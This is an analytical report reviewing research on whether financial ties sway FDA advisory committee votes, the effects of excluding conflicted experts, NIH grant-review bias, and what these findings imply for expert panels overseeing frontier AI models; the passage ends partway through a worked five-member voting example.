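A better test compares members within the same meeting and leaves out unanimous votes. Lurie and colleagues calculated a relative risk, here the share of tied members who voted for the drug divided by the share of untied members who did. With a relative risk of 1.2, if 50% of untied members vote yes, 60% of tied members do. For members with ties to a competitor, the relative risk was 1.20, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 1.12 to 1.28. For members with ties to the sponsor, it was 0.74, which would mean they were less likely than untied members to vote for the drug. But only 11 meetings had usable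 data on sponsor ties, and the interval of 0.39 to 1.39 is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

The researchers checked the result by simulation. For each meeting, they assumed a tied member had the same chance of voting yes as the untied members, and drew the votes at random 100,000 times. If competitor ties made no difference, members with those ties would have cast about 29.5 votes for the drugs on average. They cast 36, just outside the range that chance would explain.

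Oddly, advisers with a stake in a competitor were more favorable to the sponsor's drug. Lurie and colleagues thought their data might have included too few sponsor ties to detect an effect, or that FDA staff might have screened out people with ties to the sponsor more strictly. They also suggested that any tie might be a sign that someone is comfortable with industry and thinks well of its products.

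The FDA drew nearly the opposite lesson from Lurie's data. It argued that researchers should score each vote by the voter's own financial interest, so an adviser with shares in a competitor votes against her interest when she supports the sponsor's drug. Scored that way, advisers tended to vote against their interests. This scoring is fair for two drugs that compete for the same patients. But it assumes that a competitor always loses when the FDA approves a rival's drug, and a competitor developing a similar drug may benefit from a lenient decision.

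Lurie and colleagues wrote that nobody would tolerate that much bias in a jury. They also described their relative risk of 1.10 for ties of any kind as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug. That overstates the finding, because the figure applies to individual members' votes, not the meeting's outcome. In testimony for CSPI (2024), the consumer group he later joined, Lurie called the relationship between ties and voting "small" and urged the FDA to keep asking its committees to vote.

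Ties can matter a great deal at one meeting even when their average effect is small. In 2005, an FDA committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. If the FDA had excluded the tied members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting took place after Lurie's study period, and the vote would not have qualified anyway because the FDA had classified the meeting as a general matter. The tied members may have sincerely thought more highly of the drugs before any company paid them. But the case shows that removing conflicted votes can reverse the advice of a split committee, and a regulator needs advice most in close cases.

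The FDA later paid a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to repeat Lurie's analysis on a larger sample. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added the committees on medical devices and on biological products such as vaccines, and extended the period to early 2008. It reused most of Lurie's meetings, so the two sets of results overlap.

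| | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with a usable vote | 76 | 172 |
| Relative risk of a vote for the product, ties to the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| Relative risk, competitor ties | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| Relative risk, ties to either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |
| Outcomes changed by removing tied voters | 0 of 43 | 7 of 139 |

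Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. In the larger sample, the intervals for all three kinds of tie include 1, so the relative risks no longer show a clear difference between members with and without ties. The simulation still showed a difference for competitor ties, with 95 votes in favor of the products compared with the 82.5 that Ackerley and colleagues expected.

Six of the seven changed outcomes created or broke a tied vote. The other would have turned a yes into a no. That was in May 2007, when a committee voted 9 to 6 that the benefits of FluMist, a flu vaccine given as a nasal spray, would exceed its risks for children from 12 to 59 months old with no history of wheezing. Ackerley and colleagues also repeated the test of margins without the unanimous votes. Removing members with ties to the sponsor made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18, as one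 would expect if their ties made no difference.

Ackerley and colleagues reported no evidence that a financial interest increases votes in its favour, but their method could have missed some. They gave the same weight to a consulting contract, a small shareholding and a company's grant to the member's university. They also counted members with ties to both the sponsor and a competitor in both groups, so the sponsor group included people with interests on both sides.

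### Ties to the sponsor alone

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, grouped members with ties to both sides separately. Her data covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. She estimated how each type of tie changed the odds of a vote for the sponsor, using a statistical model that considers several factors at once.

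Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a member with a 50% chance of voting yes has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises those odds to 1.49, which is a chance of about 60%. The last column of the table converts each of Pham-Kanter's main results this way, assuming that a member without financial ties has a 50% chance.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote for the sponsor | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
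|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, gave similar figures at a conference, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. She said a tie to the sponsor raised the chance of a vote for approval by about 10 percentage points. For members who had sat on the sponsor's advisory board or held an ownership stake, the chance rose from 50% to 85%. Members who had done research for several competitors in the same class of drugs voted no differently from members without ties.

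The kind of tie mattered at least as much as whether a member had one. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2016), a press release from the journal's publisher, lists the ties associated with more votes for the sponsor when a member had them only with that company: owning part of it, sitting on its advisory board or a steering committee, and giving paid talks for it. Consulting, the most common tie at 34% of those reported, isn't on the list. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties.

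A company's advisory board gives it expert advice, often on how to develop or present its products. A committee member who sat on one may have spent years hearing the sponsor's case for a drug and may have helped shape the studies that the committee is now judging. Paid speakers are also used to presenting a company's products in a good light. Someone who works for several rival companies depends less on each and has probably heard each one's criticisms of the others. These explanations fit the pattern, but voting records can't show which is right, or whether companies invite people who already like their drugs.

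Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, a medical publisher, that "not all ties are alike" and that simply counting them would lose some of the good along with the bad. A regulator could therefore exclude a member of the sponsor's advisory board but keep a researcher with grants from four companies, even though the researcher has more ties.

The evidence that a tie to the sponsor alone affects voting is stronger than the evidence that a second tie cancels that effect. The odds ratio for members tied only to the sponsor is 1.49, and if such ties made no difference, chance would produce a ratio at least that far from 1 about 3% of the time. For members tied to both sides, the estimate is 1.16, and working back from the published p-value gives an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.75. That range includes 1.49, so the two groups may not differ. The same calculation for sponsor-only advisory board seats gives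 a range of about 1.6 to 15, so the data support an effect but don't show precisely how large it is.

Her result is also hard to reconcile with the Eastern Research Group's. A rise from 50% to 60% is a relative risk of 1.2, which is above the top of Ackerley's interval for sponsor ties. Members with ties to both sides may have diluted Ackerley's estimate, and the two studies also covered different years and sets of committees. It is hard to say how much each of these explains the gap without a study that applies both methods to the same votes.

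### Fewer ties, and fewer findings

Studies that include later years have mostly found no link between conflicts and votes. Xu and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2017) also looked at advisers with appearance authorizations. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of all FDA advisory committee members from 2008 to 2014 and another of the cancer drugs committee from 2000 to 2014. Neither study found an association.

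Khan and colleagues found no link between financial ties and votes at the gastrointestinal committee either. They examined 476 votes, 74 of them from members with a conflict, at 34 meetings between 1998 and 2018. The odds ratio was 1.18 for members with ties to the sponsor and 0.94 for members with ties to a competitor. But the interval for sponsor ties ran from 0.56 to 2.39, which includes both no effect and the 1.49 that Pham-Kanter found. Only 33 votes came from members with sponsor ties, so the study could have missed a moderate bias. Khan and colleagues also tested each factor separately because they had too few votes to adjust for several at once.

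Members with conflicts cast about a third of the gastrointestinal committee's votes from 1996 to 2005, but no more than about a tenth in any later five-year period. From 2006 on, no voting member had a declared conflict with the sponsor. FDA policies probably caused much of this decline. Once the agency stops seating people with ties to the sponsor, researchers cannot use its votes to measure how such people vote. A finding of no association between ties and votes in these years may mean that the rules work, that the remaining ties were too weak to matter, or that the sample was too small.

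### Why the definition of a tie changes the answer

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that committee members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow measure were slightly more likely to vote for approval. When they used a broader measure, members with ties were significantly less likely to do so.

The likely reason is that the two measures count different people as having ties. The FDA's measure covers interests in companies that a particular meeting could affect. A broader measure adds people with looser links to drug companies, which experienced researchers collect over a career. The broader the measure, the more the tied group consists of senior experts and the untied group of people who are newer to the field or work outside it.

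Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence that votes depend on advisers' characteristics, such as their expertise. They also found that when a 2007 law effectively excluded conflicted members, average expertise fell and votes for approval rose. If experienced advisers are harder to persuade, a broad measure of ties would correlate with votes against approval even if company money had changed no one's mind. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also reports that links with advocacy groups influenced votes, both for and against approval.

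The better measure depends on the question. The narrow one is better for asking whether a current stake in the outcome sways a vote. The broad one may be better for asking whether an industry has shaped a whole field's outlook, but it can't separate that outlook from knowledge of the subject. The Institute of Medicine criticised an extreme case in 1992, a definition so broad that the label no longer distinguished anyone.

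Separating the effect of money from that of experience requires estimating both. *Experts and Financial Ties* (Camara and Kyle, 2016) uses a structural model, which infers from people's choices the hidden qualities that could have produced them. In models of this type, a drug is either worth approving or not, and each member has an imperfect impression of which it is. A member's skill is how often her impression is right, and her bias is how readily she votes yes when she is unsure. A skilled member tends to vote for good drugs and against bad ones, while a member biased towards approval votes yes more often for both.

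Camara and Kyle used the financial ties that advisers disclosed in their scientific publications as well as those reported to the government. They found that advisers with ties were more likely to vote in favour of a drug and were also more skilled. This would help explain why studies that compare only the number of yes votes disagree, since experience and bias may push an adviser's vote in opposite directions.

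The weakness of the approach is that the model has to infer whether a drug deserved approval, since nobody observes this directly, and its estimate of each member's skill depends on that inference. If most of a committee made the same mistake, a model that relied on their votes would tend to rate those members as skilled. Camara and Kyle's results are therefore useful evidence that experts with ties tend to know more, but weaker evidence about how many decisions those experts got right.

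### Ties that a vote study can miss

Most of these studies rely on the FDA's disclosures about its members, so their data may omit payments made earlier, later or through another organisation.

Hayes's *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* cites an analysis of 385 meetings held after Congress tightened the rules. Few members had current conflicts, but at 27% of the meetings at least one voting member had a past financial tie. The influence of a past tie may fade, or a member may remain grateful to a company that funded her early work. A study that counts a member who is still grateful as having no ties will understate any difference in voting between members with ties and those without.

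In 2018, the journal *Science* published an investigation of payments that drug companies made to FDA advisers after the votes. These payments raise a different problem, because an adviser can truthfully report no conflict at the meeting and still expect a company to reward her vote later. Criminal law covers a job she is already negotiating, but not that expectation. Companies and the FDA both want the leading specialists in a disease, so many advisers would have received industry money however they voted. The total that companies paid therefore can't show whether they were rewarding votes. A better test would compare later payments to members who voted yes and members who voted no at the same meeting, ideally alongside similar specialists who never served on a committee. If companies paid the yes voters more, it would still be unclear whether they were rewarding the vote or hiring people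 who liked the drug.

Indirect ties are also common among the members who represent the public. FDA committees normally include a patient representative and a consumer representative. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) found that at 38% of 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one of the two was active in an advocacy organisation that received money from drug companies. At 10.7% of the meetings, the organisation's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. The true rates are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that an organisation had no drug company donors if they couldn't identify any.

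The public couldn't see many of these links because representatives often didn't disclose them at the meeting, and those who named the organisation didn't have to name its donors. The FDA may know about some of these links and have granted appearance authorizations for them. But members could easily overlook the part of the disclosure form that asks about such relationships, which is headed "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the form.

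Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common these ties are but did not test whether the ties changed any votes. A patient whose charity receives drug company money may support a drug because she has the disease and wants a treatment. But Kanter and Mankowitz note that at least 60% of votes aren't unanimous, and that the two representatives could decide a close one.

### What the votes can't settle

The most important limit on these estimates is that researchers see only the votes of people the FDA allowed to vote. The transcripts Lurie studied gave a reason for only four of the 22 recusals, and those four people included a lead investigator on a related clinical trial and the inventor of a competing product. Such people may be the most likely to show bias. The estimates therefore apply to the milder conflicts that remain after screening and don't measure the effect of having no recusal rules.

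People who speak at the public part of FDA meetings go through no such screening. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review, found mixed evidence on whether members with financial conflicts vote differently, but speakers with conflicts consistently had higher odds of favouring the product, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* reports that 43% of the public speakers at 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023 had a conflict.

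Public speakers choose to come, and companies help some of them get there, so the FDA's screening does not explain the whole contrast. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 occasions when a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting. A sponsor has little reason to fly in a critic, so much of the pattern may come from whom companies choose to support rather than from speakers changing their minds.

Members' opinions may also lead to their financial ties, rather than the other way around. A company looking for a paid speaker or an advisory board member is likely to choose someone who already thinks well of its treatment. Recusing that member removes a supporter who would have voted yes without the money. The ideal experiment would assign ties to experts at random, but nobody is going to run it. Researchers could partly address the problem by comparing the same person's votes before and after she first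 takes a company's money, but companies may make their offers just as her views are changing.

Voting records also don't show how members influence each other in discussion. A respected cardiologist with a financial tie who explains away a safety signal may persuade three colleagues without ties, and all four then vote yes. A study comparing the votes of tied and untied members at that meeting would find no difference, even though the cardiologist's tie may have decided the result. Lurie and Ackerley tried to account for this by checking whether meetings with more conflicts had more favourable outcomes. Neither found a clear link, but the test is weak because the share of tied members also varies with the subject and the committee.

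Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, used meeting transcripts to model how FDA committees learn, and found that deliberation significantly increased the accuracy of their decisions. If members learn from one another, a biased member can mislead the others, and a tied member who knows the subject well can teach them. *Do Expert Panelists Herd*, another study of FDA committees, models some members as following earlier votes. Where that happens, a tied member who votes early could influence the votes of untied members, which researchers use for comparison.

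Most of the studies count votes for the product, but a favourable vote may be the right one, and more of them would be an improvement if the untied members were too cautious. To find out whether tied advisers are wrong more often, researchers need a standard outside the committee. In a 2015 report, Golec and Cooper used two: the FDA's final decision and the stock market's prediction. RAPS's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees* explains that investors see almost the same information as the advisers, so the sponsor's share price should reflect a drug's prospects. Golec and Cooper suggested that conflicts might affect individual votes but rarely the result that observers expected from the committee. According to Policy & Medicine, a trade website, committees with conflicted members agreed with both standards more often than committees without them.

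Agreement with the FDA is a doubtful measure of whether an adviser voted correctly. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that when the agency and its advisers disagreed, the agency was more likely to favour approval. An adviser who leans towards approval will therefore agree with the agency more often, whether or not her judgment is better. Share prices have a similar problem, because investors try to predict what the FDA will do. A better test would be whether a drug later proved harmful or ineffective, but that evidence takes years to arrive and exists mainly for drugs the FDA approved.

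### Which findings could carry over to AI?

An AI oversight body would deal with a few developers, most of them rivals, and many of its experts would have ties to more than one. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that the body shouldn't treat an expert with grants from three developers as three times as conflicted as one with grants from a single developer. It would have a stronger reason to recuse an expert who sits on the advisory board of the developer whose model is under review, or who is paid to promote that developer's products.

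How well ties to rivals balance one another depends on the question before the panel. If the panel is advising on whether one developer may release a model, a tie to a rival might offset a tie to that developer. If it is advising on a testing standard for every frontier model, all the developers may want a lenient standard, and ties to different developers would then favor the same outcome. Lurie and Ackerley left general matters out of their voting analyses, so their results don't cover that case. The COX-2 meeting, which the FDA classified as a general matter, had one of the widest gaps on record between the votes of members with ties and those without.

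The FDA evidence also gives little support to the fear that experts with ties to a rival will vote to block a developer's model. Drug advisers with ties to a competitor were, if anything, slightly more favorable to the sponsor. But drug companies usually sell many products, and one rejection may do little for any particular competitor. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a long delay to one model could greatly benefit each of the others. Experts with ties to those rivals may therefore have a stronger incentive to obstruct than the drug advisers did.

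AI advisers could have more money at stake than FDA advisers did. In 2006, the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported Lurie's findings that 80% of committee members' consulting agreements were for $10,000 or less and 70% of their investments were for $25,000 or less. Golec and Vernon (2009) found in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest* that committee meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the share prices of the companies involved. An adviser with $20,000 of shares therefore had little to gain from her vote. John Calfee, an economist at the business-oriented American Enterprise Institute, told the Times that leading doctors tended to put their professional reputations ahead of their financial interests. A former AI engineer whose savings are mostly in one company's shares may have far more at stake, and Calfee's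 argument about reputation may not hold for her.

Research grants and access to models are likely to be the most common ties among AI academics. Kanter found that researchers who worked for several competing companies voted like members without ties, which is mildly reassuring about grants. There is no FDA evidence about access, because a drug adviser doesn't need a sponsor's permission to study the disease. The FDA voting studies also provide little evidence about money that reaches an expert through a foundation, since Kanter and Mankowitz counted such ties but didn't test their effect.

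The finding that removing conflicted votes rarely changes the outcome is the least likely to carry over to AI panels, because it depends on how many members have ties. The average product meeting in Ackerley's data had 12.4 members, and 21% of the people attending had a conflict, or two or three per meeting. If each was 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, as Pham-Kanter's estimate for ties only to the sponsor suggests, together they would add about a quarter of a yes vote on average. On a 12-member AI panel where ten people had such ties, the same bias would add one vote. If all ten had ties as influential as a seat on the sponsor's advisory board, it would add more than three, enough to turn a 7–5 vote against release into an 8–4 vote for it.

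## What is lost when conflicted experts are excluded?

A regulator that excludes an adviser because of her financial ties avoids her possible bias but also loses her knowledge. Congress tried a stricter rule between 2007 and 2012, limiting how many waivers the FDA could grant. Around the same time, the agency paid consultants to find out whether it could fill its committees with experts who needed no waiver. An economist has also measured the trade-off between knowledge and bias in the awarding of medical research grants, where judgments are easier to check afterwards than in drug reviews.

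### The cap on waivers

Pressure for a stricter rule grew after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, a COX-2 inhibitor, in 2004. The FDA had granted waivers to four of the six members of the committee that recommended approving it in 1999, according to *FDA Advisory Committees: An Empirical Examination of Conflicts of Interest* (2013), a report by Golec and Cooper for the Searle Civil Justice Institute at George Mason University's law school. A 2005 House bill to bar members with conflicts altogether failed, and Congress limited waivers instead in 2007.

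*FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* (Williams, 2009), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a law that required the FDA to reduce the share of its advisers who received waivers or similar written exceptions. The agency had to calculate that share for fiscal year 2007, then lower it each year by 5% of the 2007 figure, to 95% of the 2007 share in fiscal 2008 and 75% of it in fiscal 2012. The law also required the agency to recruit more widely, for instance by advertising at conferences and contacting institutions that receive federal grants.

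On paper, the cap was mild. In a 2008 review of 83 meetings held in 2004 and 2006, GAO found that 200 members, about 16% of participants, had permission to take part despite a conflict or the appearance of one. If the 2007 rate was also 16%, the cap would have allowed 15.2% in its first year and 12% in its last.

The FDA ended up far below that. GAO reported waiver rates of zero to almost 4% for fiscal 2015 to 2024, after the cap was repealed. The older figure also counts permissions for appearance problems, but adding those would raise the recent figures for drug committees to only about 5%. So the repeal didn't bring waivers back, and the cap can't be the main reason they became rare. The FDA kept its own $50,000 limit until 2019, and the Obama administration took further steps against conflicted members from 2009. On the gastrointestinal committee, members with conflicts were already casting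 far fewer votes before the cap began.

The evidence on vacancies is thinner. In the Searle report, Golec and Cooper write that the director of the FDA's drug centre said the restrictions made it difficult to fill vacancies with people experienced in highly technical drug science. The director had to find those people, so the complaint deserves weight, but it doesn't show how many seats were empty or how many meetings went ahead without someone the agency needed.

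The difficulty predates the cap. In interviews for GAO's 2008 review, FDA staff and former advisers generally agreed that the experts the agency wanted were the same leading experts companies wanted for their research. *Conflicted Scientists* (McComas et al., 2005) had called this the "shared pool" dilemma. FDA officials also told GAO that word of mouth was their most effective way to recruit, although it could produce only a limited number of names. Leading specialists tend to recommend other leading specialists, so word of mouth may have made the pool look smaller and more conflicted than it was.

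The clearest evidence of a loss is still Cooper and Golec's finding that advisers' expertise fell and votes for approval rose after the 2007 law. In their earlier Searle report, they found no change in how often members with conflicts voted for approval under the stricter rules. If both findings are right, the rise came from members without conflicts, probably including newcomers. That would fit the idea that less experienced advisers are easier to persuade, but a comparison of votes before and after a law can't rule out other causes. For example, the FDA may have brought stronger drugs to its committees in the later years.

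It is also hard to tell which change lowered expertise, because the cap, the FDA's dollar limit and a general reluctance to seek waivers all came within a few years of each other. An AI regulator could reasonably conclude that the FDA lost some expertise by excluding conflicted advisers, but not that a cap of a particular size would have the same effect.

### The argument over repeal

Congress removed the cap in 2012, after a coalition of 80 patient groups lobbied for looser rules. They argued, according to the Searle report, that a near ban on conflicted members slowed the FDA's reviews, kept leading experts from informing its decisions and held back innovation. Golec and Cooper also cite a survey in which about 60% of academic medical researchers said that industry involvement had contributed to their most important scientific work. If that is typical, a rule against industry ties excludes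 many researchers because of the work that qualified them to advise.

According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Must Maintain Conflict of Interest Waivers, Gottlieb Argues*, an FDA deputy commissioner argued that advisory committees would matter less to the agency if it couldn't issue waivers. FDA staff don't have to follow advisory votes, and they will probably give those votes less weight if excluding conflicted experts leaves a panel that knows less about the drug than they do.

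The people making these arguments had interests of their own. Many patient organisations take money from drug companies, the Searle institute's board of overseers included a Pfizer lawyer, and more waivers would make it easier for the FDA to recruit. These interests don't refute the arguments, but they are a reason to want supporting data.

Opponents of waivers argued that even small financial interests could distort a recommendation. Pham-Kanter wrote in 2014 that concerns about members' financial relationships remained after the 2012 law relaxed the rules. Her finding that advisers with ties only to the sponsor tended to favour the sponsor gives those concerns some support.

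A cap on waivers also has a flaw however biased advisers are: it applies to the whole agency, while conflicts cluster in certain fields, such as cancer drugs. Under a binding cap, the FDA might refuse a waiver to a cancer specialist it badly needed because it had already granted several to people it needed less. The problem would be worse for an AI body, because its conflicts would cluster around the few questions that only people from the developers can answer.

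### Could the FDA have built panels without conflicts?

In October 2007, a month after the president signed the law, the FDA received a study of its advisory committees from Eastern Research Group, the consulting firm that later repeated Lurie's voting analysis. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) covered 124 standing members at 16 meetings held between December 2005 and October 2006. Of these members, 32 had waivers.

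They scored each member's expertise on four measures: total years of experience, years of clinical experience, number of publications, and the H-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. They rescaled each measure so that the lowest member scored 0 and the highest scored 1, then averaged the four.

Members with waivers had an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.31 for members without them, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. A member would need 260 more publications to raise her score by that much through publishing alone. Members with waivers averaged 233 publications and 28 years of experience, compared with 149 publications and 25 years for the others.

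Ackerley and colleagues found no significant relationship between a panel member's expertise and the dollar value of their conflict, and the weak correlation they did find was negative. The median value was $14,500, and 17% of the conflicts were worth more than $50,000. A panel may therefore lose less expertise by limiting the size of members' stakes than by limiting how many members have them, because a size limit doesn't disproportionately exclude the best-qualified people.

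The firm then tried to find substitutes for 17 members who had waivers, all from the four meetings with the most waivers, which were the hardest cases. Its researchers searched publication databases for heavily published authors in each member's field, examined about 212 of them more closely, and kept 70. This took about 88 hours, or a little over five hours for each seat.

FDA staff then checked the candidates' published papers for declared financial interests. Of the 70 candidates, 32 had disclosed a financial relationship with a drug company, five had indirect ties such as company grants, and 30 had stated that they had no conflicts. The staff found no information on the other three.

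| Field | Members to replace | Alternatives found | Alternatives stating no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical neurology | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Oncology, haematology and urology | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Pharmacology | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Biostatistics | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Oncology nursing | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Health literacy | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Endocrinology | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Lung disease and asthma | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 70 | 30 |

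By this count, the FDA could have replaced everyone except one of the pharmacologists. But in endocrinology and lung disease, replacement depended on a single person agreeing to serve.

The alternatives also looked at least as qualified. Ackerley and colleagues gave them an average expertise score of 0.54, but this isn't comparable with the 0.40 for members with waivers because it leaves out clinical experience and, judging by the individual scores, the firm seems to have scaled it against a narrower group. The H-index, which avoids both problems, averages about 46 for the 70 alternatives and 32 for the 17 members when calculated from the individual figures. That difference is expected, since the researchers had looked for people with many publications.

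Nobody contacted the 70 candidates. Some would have declined, and others might have been ineffective on a committee, which can't be judged from a publication list. The researchers did not account for the balance of region, sex and ethnicity that the FDA has to consider. They also measured general standing in a field rather than knowledge of the drug on the agenda, a limitation they called significant.

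The search for conflicts was also unreliable. When the FDA applied it to the 17 members with waivers, it found a disclosed financial conflict for only 11, and three had stated in print that they had none. If candidates with conflicts disclosed and denied them at the same rates, the 32 who disclosed one would imply about 49 in all, including about nine of the 30 who claimed to have none. That would leave roughly 21 conflict-free candidates for 17 seats, not all of them in the right fields. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it may be too pessimistic because the search counted a relationship with any drug company, while the law covers only companies that a particular meeting could affect. Some of the 32 could probably have served without a waiver.

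Ackerley and colleagues concluded that the ability to create conflict-free panels was "speculative", and that screening candidates before each meeting would cost much more than current recruitment and could delay decisions. FDA's *New Steps to Improve Advisory Committee Processes* cited the study as evidence that it was difficult to assemble highly qualified experts without conflicts.

Six consumer and science groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. In a letter to the commissioner, they pointed out that the consultants had found the 70 candidates, 30 of them without declared conflicts, in 88 hours of work (FDAnews, *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say*, 2007). One of the groups, CSPI, wanted the FDA to adopt the draft rules it had issued in March 2007 (Quality Digest, *FDA Could Find Independent Experts*, 2007). Those rules included the voting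 ban that the FDA later dropped, and would have excluded anyone with more than $50,000 a year in industry ties.

The groups were right that the study doesn't demonstrate a shortage, since a modest search found plausible substitutes for most seats in the hardest cases. The firm was right that a list of names isn't a committee, but it said a proper search would cost much more without estimating how much. The FDA also had an interest in the answer, because it had commissioned the study, searched for conflicts and helped write that part of the report.

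An AI body could run the same search in a few weeks of staff time, a small effort given the importance of a decision about a frontier model. But the search finds people who publish, so it would work for statisticians and virologists and miss many of the engineers who know how a developer trains and monitors its models. The body would also need to ask candidates directly about shares in private companies, which their papers may not mention.

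### Better informed and more biased

Medical research grants offer a cleaner test of what a biased expert contributes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sends most applications to committees of working scientists, who may be judging work close to their own. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) found that these reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. On balance, the benefits of their expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from their bias.

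*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier draft, describes the design, though its figures may differ somewhat from the published ones. Li assembled almost 100,000 applications, with the names of the reviewers at each meeting. She counted reviewers as related to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Simply comparing applicants with and without related reviewers would mislead, because reviewers are more likely to have cited good scientists. Li got around this by distinguishing permanent committee members, who serve four-year terms, from temporary ones, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Suppose three reviewers at the same meeting have cited each of two applicants. For the first applicant, two of the three are permanent members, and for the second, only one is. The applicants are about equally well known to the committee,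 but the first is known to more of its influential members. If the committee treats them differently, the relationship is a more likely cause than their quality.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Researchers often apply for these grants when the work is nearly finished, and publish it even if they are rejected. She matched application titles to the applicants' later papers and counted citations, keeping only papers published too soon for the grant to have affected them.

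Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in the quality of the application. Li separated this total effect into bias and expertise. She found that reviewers favoured applicants whose work was related to their own. But by the draft's measure, committees were also over 50% more discerning about applicants who worked in the same area as at least one permanent member, so having a reviewer who understood their work helped strong applicants and hurt weak ones.

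Treating these applicants as though no influential reviewer knew their field would have removed both effects and lowered the quality of the research the NIH funded by 2 to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), which summarises the published paper, gives a loss of around 3%. This slightly favours keeping the related reviewers, but an agency that valued public trust highly could accept a 3% loss in order to exclude them.

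The draft also contains a simple model of why a committee might listen to a reviewer it knows is biased. Suppose a project is worth funding if its quality is above 60 out of 100, and a reviewer's estimates of quality are spread evenly from 0 to 100. An impartial reviewer recommends everything above 60. A reviewer who gets satisfaction worth 10 points from seeing her field funded recommends everything above 50. The projects she recommends still average 75, so a committee that can't judge them itself does better by following her advice than by rejecting everything.

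An expert with a bias of 40 points recommends everything above 20, and the average of what she recommends falls to 60. If her bias is any larger, the committee should ignore her. (The numbers are illustrative, but the idea of a threshold comes from Li's model.) This supports waivers for moderate conflicts and exclusion for severe ones. It assumes that the committee knows about the relationship and roughly how strong the bias is, which real panels often don't.

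Li's measure of closeness wasn't financial. The bias she found is more like the shared outlook that critics see among AI safety researchers than the bias a former engineer might have from owning company shares, which could be much stronger. Knowledge and bias probably often come in the same person in AI too, but the 3% figure doesn't carry over.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. A reviewer who knows a field well can predict which work its researchers will cite, and researchers in a close-knit field may cite one another generously. Some of what Li counts as expertise could therefore be familiarity with the field's tastes. Closeness also doesn't always make reviewers lenient. In *Tough Crowd*, Krisch reports a study in which the reviewers who knew a field best often gave the harshest critiques. Li's draft also allows for harsher reviews, since reviewers may see related applicants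 as competitors. An AI expert with ties to a rival developer might do the same.

Bias also does harm that citation counts would not capture. Li told Love in *When the Experts Are Biased* that scientists who expect the NIH to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research. She also told the American Economic Association that a field that looks like a club may discourage newcomers, including members of minorities. An oversight panel made up of former colleagues could also discourage the independent experts it most needs to attract.

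### An illustration with five votes

No study has measured how often AI experts judge a model's danger correctly, with or without ties. A calculation with invented accuracy rates can still show when a tied specialist is worth including. Suppose a model really is dangerous, and a panel of five must decide by majority vote whether to flag it. Five independent generalists each have a 65% chance of being right. The panel is right if at least three of them are:

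- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² = 0.3364
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 = 0.3124
- All five right: 0.65⁵ = 0.1160

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which members are right. The total is 0.7648, so the panel flags the dangerous model 76.5% of the time, more often than any of its members would alone.

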